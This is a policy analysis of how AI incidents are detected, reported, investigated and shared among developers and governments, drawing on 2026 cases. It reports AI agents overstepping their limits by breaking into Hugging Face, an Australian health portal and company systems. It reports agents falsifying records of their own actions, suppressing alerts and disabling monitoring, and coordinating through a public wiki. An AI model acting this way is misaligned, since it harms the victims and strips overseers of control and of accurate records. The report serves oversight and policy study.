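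Most of SB 53's definition clearly didn't apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the part on deception applied. Outside investigators later found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI could argue that the deception was aimed at the test's scoring system, not the company, and that a few false entries didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Snow gave his verdict 16 days before this evidence came out.

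Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress at the time of the interview and had a reason to feel vindicated. But OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has also called for strengthening SB 53.

The public would have learned little from a report to California in any case. According to CalMatters (2025), the state shares the contents of incident reports only with legislators and the governor, and may first remove what companies call trade secrets. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will start producing a report on the incidents reported to it.

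### Six days on site

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned only the first visit. OpenAI invited them back once to clear up questions about the data, and again to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

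METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, put more weight on agents looking for solutions online, although it also described their interest in the scoring. The motive affects what a developer should do next, because hiding the answers better would hinder agents that are looking for them but wouldn't stop agents that are trying to learn how to trick the scorer.

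The agreed scope prevented the investigators from commenting on how OpenAI had behaved. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. A regulator or a court would probably ask first what OpenAI knew and when. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that this remained "an open question".

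Even within the agreed dates, the data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. METR couldn't explain, for example, why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the engagement. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30. METR states that these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

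METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. METR writes that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited again.

More time would have helped too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies deal with the causes. A narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

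### Event, detection and notification

Complaints about slow reporting often combine the time a developer takes to notice an incident with the time it then waits before telling anyone. Hoefer makes this point about a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the police in Philadelphia. The table lists the dates separately for that case and three others. A dash marks a date missing from the published accounts.

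| Incident | Event | Developer detects it | Developer notifies those affected | From event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September, after 72 days | Early October | At least 75 days |
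| Test visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | — | — | — |

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files, some of them not public, on a portal for Australian health statistics. The Australian government said that the agent had not accessed personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an e-mail to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the e-mail. He made the breach public on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

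Based on OpenAI's account, it found the breach no earlier than 1 August, when 44 of the 84 days had already passed. It then took another 10 to 40 days to notify Australia. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, admitted that the company should have been much faster.

Slow detection was an even larger part of the problem in Philadelphia. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about one of the cases. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic noticed 72 days later and then told the police within about eleven days, so even a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of detection would have removed only a small part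 of the delay.

Late detection had a different consequence in the case of the 20 visa applications. The model filed some in May and others in August, and Anthropic could have prevented the later ones if it had noticed the first ones in May and corrected the fault. The direct harm was slight, because none of the applications was processed and the State Department said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic did report the episode to the government itself, and disclosed it publicly in October.

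Legal deadlines run from the developer's discovery of an incident, so they can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. To discover incidents sooner, developers have to search their own records. One company's public report can prompt another to do this, and can also help prevent new incidents. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins of its own. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review after the Hugging Face attack. For that review, AI tools searched 50 petabytes of data and flagged material for people to examine.

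### Singapore asks for immediate notice

The Medicare case worried other governments. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Lehane replied two days later that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" it has identified an incident. He gave no deadline, and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

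OpenAI's condition lets the company make the most important decision, which is how much confidence it needs. Lehane reasonably pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to be told immediately. Reporting in stages, as under the EU's Code of Practice, can satisfy both. The Hugging Face case is a reason for an early first report, since OpenAI didn't understand what had happened until it contacted the victim.

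Lehane said he would like to see norms similar to those for reporting software flaws, and he supported making them law. OpenAI currently lets affected organisations decide whether it names them in public. This protects victims from embarrassment but makes it harder for outsiders to count incidents or check a company's account of them.

### What never reached the record

Some incidents became known only because outsiders looked for them. Four security specialists found that, between 11 May and 2 July, agents had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI systems. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about this, but it wouldn't say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Without that date, outsiders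 can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after the specialists found the edits.

OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies, so the missing report doesn't prove a breach of the law. Google confirmed on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests in May.

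The largest gap between what was reported to officials and what is publicly known appears in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told the state attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press's timeline of notable events from July to October includes only a handful involving OpenAI. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

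Securities filings are unlikely to fill the gap. Companies listed on a stock market have to disclose what matters to investors, but many AI incidents are too small to affect a large company's finances. Unlisted developers don't have the same duty, and Anthropic filed for a listing only in October 2026.

Researchers often turn instead to public databases, which volunteers and other researchers compile largely from press reports. The founder of the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, argues that companies repeat one another's mistakes because the field has no shared record of its failures. A database built from press reports can supply part of that record, but only for events that somebody noticed and a journalist thought worth reporting. It covers harm from products in use much better than near-misses inside a company. Before Anthropic's disclosures, no such database could have contained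 the Philadelphia tip, which ended up in a spam folder.

Counts from these databases are also poor measures of safety. Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents. One publishes 40 of them, while the other publishes none and journalists discover five of the other's. The more open company would look eight times as dangerous. The totals also rise when newspapers become more interested in AI, even if the systems are no less safe. A mandatory reporting system that included near-misses would reduce this bias, provided every developer used the same definition and someone checked for missing reports.

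### Seven proposals

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the US states and the EU. The table sets each beside a case that it would address.

| Recommendation | Relevant case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near-misses reportable | OpenAI's unreported warning signs of May and June |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications, which both happened during tests |
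| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses | METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation and worked within its limits |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible | Attempted hacks of a Canadian government site that nobody could firmly attribute |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | State attorneys general had to write to OpenAI about its records |
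| Test a safe harbour, to encourage early and candid reports | California's suit, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Repairs to OpenAI's monitoring system that METR and Redwood had not verified |

Lawmakers could adopt the first two by changing a definition, but the receiving agency would need more staff to read the reports and notice when two companies had described the same fault. If one developer had more than 80 losses of control during testing, a system that also collected near-misses from every developer could easily receive hundreds of reports a year.

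Identifying the responsible agent is technically harder. Transluce found that AI agents tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently link them to the company. On the German site, the agents had revealed their origin themselves. Developers could label all their agents' web traffic, although an agent that escapes its limits might also lose the label. Logs at the edge of the developer's own network would be harder for an agent to avoid, so the rule on preserving data is important here too.

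Such a rule would also save time after an incident. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird directed OpenAI to keep everything related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). OpenAI had announced its role two weeks earlier. It says it preserved the storage of the server it shut down on 5 July, but a company that deleted its logs on a normal schedule could lose evidence before any letter arrived.

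### The case for a safe harbour

The safe harbour is the most difficult of the seven proposals, because governments would have to give up some of their power to punish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that developers hesitate to reveal information that could expose them to legal claims, so the law should protect them from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system.

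OpenAI's experience gives other developers reason to hesitate. The attorneys general wrote that its "alarming misconduct" might have broken state and federal law. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena over what he called the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on 16 November.

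The threat of punishment alone may not be enough to make developers report. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects reporting a near-miss to cost it $10 million in legal claims, and sees a 10% chance that the event will come out anyway. Staying silent then costs it $1 million on average. To make silence more expensive than reporting, the law would need to add a penalty of more than $90 million for concealment, since 10% of $100 million is $10 million. If a safe harbour cut the expected cost of reporting to $2 million, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low in either case, but the EU's fines could be high enough.

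Real companies have been more forthcoming than this calculation predicts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed or confirmed further incidents in September and October, after the attorneys general began to act. They may have expected researchers to find the incidents anyway, or valued their reputation with governments. This was before California sued, so it's too early to know whether the suit will make developers more cautious.

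### What the California suit would lose

Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair and misleading business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community at large. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and points to the reports it has published. No court has ruled on the claims.

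Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. Besides the 80 losses of control, he cites the company's October announcement that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites an OpenAI research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less would have been safer.

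However, Bonta is suing OpenAI over how it tested its models and what it told the public, not for reporting incidents. A safe harbour that covered everything mentioned in a report would let a developer take reckless risks and then escape the consequences by reporting them. It would also take away a remedy from people outside the company who never agreed to the risk. Some of the disclosures might not have qualified for protection anyway, because Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October and the company may have had little choice about what to reveal to it.

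The amount of money at stake is unclear. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000, but it could use another measure, such as the number of misled customers. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's other demands, that it change its testing practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

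### Aviation's answer

US aviation has a system that protects reports of close calls without protecting everything in them. Pilots and air traffic controllers can send these reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, so they don't go straight to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, compares systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies.

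If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still find a violation but normally won't impose a fine or suspension. The pilot must have a clean recent record, and the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, handles accidents. Its accident reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, but injured people can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence.

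The same division would work fairly well for AI. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have reported its June alert without fear of a fine, as long as nobody had acted deliberately. The protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it harmed somebody. Developers would then have the strongest incentive to report while a warning can still prevent harm. They would lose the protection if they reported late or left out important facts.

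Anonymity would be much harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could narrow a report about hundreds of agents in a large hacking test down to two or three companies. The aviation system also protects individuals, while an AI safe harbour would protect companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Employees who report a problem against their employer's wishes would need separate protection.

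The White House task force has discussed a broader protection for cybersecurity incidents, a 12-month limit on legal liability. If that covered the incident as well as the report, it would protect a developer whose agents had already harmed someone. A narrower rule could bar the use of a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, but still let prosecutors prove the same facts from logs, witnesses and victims. California could still have sued over Hugging Face under that rule, but it might have had to leave out some of the 80 cases, and the public would then have been less likely to learn that there were so many. The agency that receives the reports could still inform the public by publishing the number of incidents and near-misses at each company every year, without the details a plaintiff would need.

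## How do developers and governments share warnings, and does competition law allow it?

A near-miss report to an authority helps other developers only after the authority has understood it and passed on the lesson. Developers can also warn one another directly, often before anyone is harmed. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI companies set up in 2023, runs a private channel for such warnings.

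The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is usually voluntary, incident reporting is usually a legal duty, and incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The table applies these terms to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

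| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | From the moment someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | From a developer to an authority | Among the developer's own teams, affected parties and outside specialists |
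| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Hugging Face breach | A warning to other developers in June that agents were leaving one another messages (none is publicly known) | OpenAI's notice to the European Commission in July | Hugging Face replacing stolen credentials and comparing evidence with OpenAI |

The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near-misses better than mandatory reports. It argues that a broad duty would produce so many reports that serious cases would be missed, and would discourage companies from sharing early signs. GovAI instead recommended that the law require companies to report near-misses. The Forum's members would be subject to that duty, so they have a stake in the outcome. The concern about volume is reasonable, but if sharing is voluntary, no authority can find out whether a company withheld a warning.

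The Forum also wants governments to ensure that taking part in a sharing scheme doesn't trigger a duty to report. Otherwise a company that tells a rival about a flaw might also have to tell a regulator, and would probably tell the rival less. Sharing and mandatory reporting are hard to separate completely, because a developer might learn of a serious incident from a rival's warning, and the reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice run from when the developer learns of it.

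### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

All the Forum's members have signed its agreement on sharing safety information. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can share:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data.
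- Threats: attempts to access or manipulate a model without authorisation, including who the attackers might be and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

If Anthropic finds a prompt that makes Claude explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it can share the prompt with the other members. Their staff can test it on their own models and strengthen the safeguards if it works. The agreement allows recipients to use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including threat detection, model evaluation and safety research. A recipient could train its model to resist the jailbreak, but it couldn't use what it learned about Claude to build a competing feature.

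The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep these exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. While preparing the agreement, it helped notify researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also developed guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

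Outsiders can't check any of this because the agreement is not public. The Forum's two accounts don't include the number of warnings, how quickly they arrived or an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. A member could receive warnings for years without contributing one. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category without helping attackers, which would at least show whether members use the channel. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told the other members in May or June 2026 that its agents were evading limits. The Forum lists "model autonomy" among its capabilities of concern, so the agreement probably allowed such a warning.

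The channel excludes non-members, including xAI, Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese companies. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so a warning shared among only six companies leaves other companies' users exposed. The Forum said in February that it would try out voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but in May it still described this as future work. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, which matters when the warning contains a working jailbreak.

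### Safety or commerce? The copying of models

Developers have also started to treat the copying of their models through distillation as a security threat. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models, but some also collect huge numbers of answers from a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service. Leading US developers reportedly began to cooperate against such copying in April 2026.

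The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that distillation is a safety risk because the student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. If the student's developer releases it openly, criminals can use those abilities unhindered. Meserole also warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that hackers linked to their governments could use the results against the United States.

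The companies also have a commercial motive, since a cheap copy takes customers from the original. JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese developers are winning customers worldwide with capable models at low prices. The Chinese government calls the accusations of copying baseless and says distillation is standard industry practice.

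Cooperation against distillation serves developers' commercial interests even where it also serves safety. If a distilled copy had safeguards as good as the original's, most of the danger from criminals would disappear, but the original developer would lose just as many sales and would surely still object. The safety case is strongest for models with dangerous abilities in hacking or biology, and weakest for a copy that is mainly good at writing marketing text.

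Whether competition law allows cooperation also depends on what the companies do together. Companies that exchange technical traces of accounts harvesting a model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation, are sharing threat information much as banks do about fraud. Jointly refusing certain customers would be much closer to a boycott. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

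### What competition law allows

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means companies can't defend them by showing they had good reasons.

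Technical warnings are the safest kind to share under competition law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce that law, said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

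An agreement to pause development is at the other extreme. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could see it as competitors agreeing to limit output, and that the risk depends on how the labs design the pause. The table combines Felstead's analysis with the 2014 statement. The rows on test results and release standards are inferences from the same principles.

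| What the developers do | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Share signs of an attack and ways to block it | Low |
| Share jailbreaks and safety test results | Probably low, but higher if the results reveal a rival's unreleased abilities or launch dates |
| Agree on common safety standards for release | Uncertain, especially if the standards keep competitors out |
| Pause individually, without any agreement | Low |
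| Sign separate contracts with one auditor, who can trigger pauses | Significant, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Agree directly with one another to pause | High, with possible illegality per se |

Of the Forum's categories, "capabilities of concern" comes closest to commercial information. If a developer warns its rivals that its next model can break into banking software, it also tells them what it plans to release and perhaps when. Rivals can also learn from a failed safety test that a launch will be late. Developers could often remove the model's name and the date without making the warning less useful.

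A pause has no such easy fix. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The scheme works best if everyone makes a firm commitment, checks that the others have stopped and penalises anyone who hasn't. But those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

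Safety may not be a valid defence either. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by a failed test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought anything from the companies. A company would still have to plan for years of litigation, including claims by state attorneys general.

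A small legal risk can stop useful cooperation because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Take a hypothetical scheme that would save a developer $20 million. Its lawyers see a 2% chance of losing a case over $1 billion in customer losses. The developer would then owe $3 billion, so the expected cost is $60 million and it stays out. If official guidance reduced the chance to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to $6 million and the developer would join. Felstead (2025) likewise argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

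Companies currently have little guidance of this kind. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued no replacement when aicentral's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* was written. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act relaxes competition rules for joint research, but it only partially protects agreements to slow development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

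### Amodei's waiver and the FTC's objection

Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed the embedded evaluators, also called for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

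A waiver that only let companies talk to each other would be much narrower than permission to limit progress together. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This gave critics reason to doubt that the waiver would stay narrow.

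Within days of the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and an exemption would let the established firms work together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, likewise objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. Some US lawmakers had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

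Ferguson's objection is strong against joint standards and limits on release. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it. The objection is weaker against an exchange of warnings, because a rival's product improves when a developer tells it about a jailbreak. Such an exchange would entrench the leading firms mainly if others couldn't join, so a waiver could require its members to admit any developer able to keep the warnings secret.

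Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to hold safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Officials have also signalled that existing law leaves room for this work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. Neither step would stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing.

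A proposal in Congress would give companies firmer protection for sharing warnings. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want an antitrust exemption for warnings about AI systems that escape human control, about hacking and biological threats, and about Chinese companies that try to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added the proposal to an annual defence bill. As Bloomberg describes it, the exemption would cover the exchange of information but not an agreement to slow down.

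Felstead considered a statute the cleanest solution for a slowdown but thought one unlikely in the near term. If the law required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. Such legislation would largely solve the antitrust problem in the United States, but it wouldn't address Ferguson's concern that regulation itself protects the leading firms.

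American permission also wouldn't bind European authorities. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lists agreements that limit technical development among those it prohibits, although it allows exceptions. The European Commission, which enforces that article, may be open to discussion. According to Fladgate, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down.

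### What a cybersecurity law protects

The United States already protects companies that share warnings about hacking. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government. An indicator could be the address of a server that attackers use. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the protections:

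- an exemption from antitrust law
- protection of attorney-client privilege
- confidential treatment of business information that a company gives to the government
- priority over conflicting state law.

The Act also requires federal agencies to set up procedures for sharing warnings with companies. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. The system can therefore handle a large volume, but these figures don't measure how many attacks the warnings prevented. For frontier AI, Meserole recommended focusing on the information that matters most, since useful signals can get lost in a large volume.

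The Act seems to cover only some of the warnings AI developers need to share. In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials and the name of OpenAI's server would probably count as threat indicators. OpenAI's earlier observation that its agents were leaving one another messages might not, because it described a model's behaviour before anyone knew of an attack. A warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen would almost certainly fall outside the Act. The Banks–Schiff proposal could fill the competition law part of this gap, but a developer might also want the Act's protections for privilege and confidentiality.

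The Act may not last. It expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed again briefly in early 2026, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, but by early November the Senate hadn't begun to debate its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal because of concerns about free speech.

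Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, depends on the law being renewed. Gold Eagle brings companies and government agencies together to find and repair software flaws quickly. Industry groups warned in July that a lapse in the law would put the programme fundamentally at risk. Developers would struggle to build a permanent warning system on legal protection that Congress renews for only a few months at a time.

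### The channel between the United States and China

Governments also need to warn one another, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another. American and Chinese negotiators discussed a notification system in New York in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which cites Reuters, the two governments could use it to warn each other about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world, or to say that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack.

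US officials had announced plans for an AI incident channel before the US and Chinese presidents met, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the two governments agreed to set up the channel and continue talks, with another round expected in November.

The channel doesn't seem to be operating yet. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two countries were planning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). There is no public record of either government using it.

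The two governments would first have to agree on what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a report is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met Triolo's test, since the company's systems were in the United States, but not Chan's.

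Triolo also pointed out that each government needs a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. US federal law doesn't clearly require this, and even if it did, Washington couldn't pass on a warning about an incident the developer hadn't noticed. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese ministry's portal instead of Australia's, China might have found the intrusion first and had to decide on its own whether it was deliberate.

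A call through the channel might prevent such a misunderstanding, but only if the other side believes the caller. A government that had ordered an attack could also claim that an AI agent had acted by accident. The caller would therefore have to support the claim with evidence such as the agent's logs, which might reveal how an advanced model works or what it can do. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect such sensitive information.

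## What safety research is done jointly, and who pays for it?

Developers have no reliable way to fix some of the flaws they are warned about. For example, no known training method guarantees that an AI agent will stay within the limits its operator sets. Several companies need the same methods, so they have reason to share the cost of finding them. Joint safety research takes four main forms: an agreed list of priorities, a pooled fund, a consortium convened by a government, and a study that a developer runs with an outside body. None of the four has much money by the industry's standards.

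### An agreed agenda: the Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff to agree on which technical safety problems most need work. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) presents the result as a "living document". A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and staff of the EU AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes. All of them took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

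The lead writers worked from earlier lists of research priorities and from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 29 governments. A steering committee of 14 and all the participants then commented over several rounds. This procedure favours priorities that hardly anyone objects to. It is a good way to find common ground between American and Chinese scientists, but a reader can't tell which proposals were dropped because somebody disagreed.

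The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because incidents kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. It also gives more weight to open-weight models, which Casper and Mindermann put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Another new concern is that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, including in safety tests. People may then struggle to understand the supervision, so the agenda calls for ways to check that a supervising model is trustworthy.

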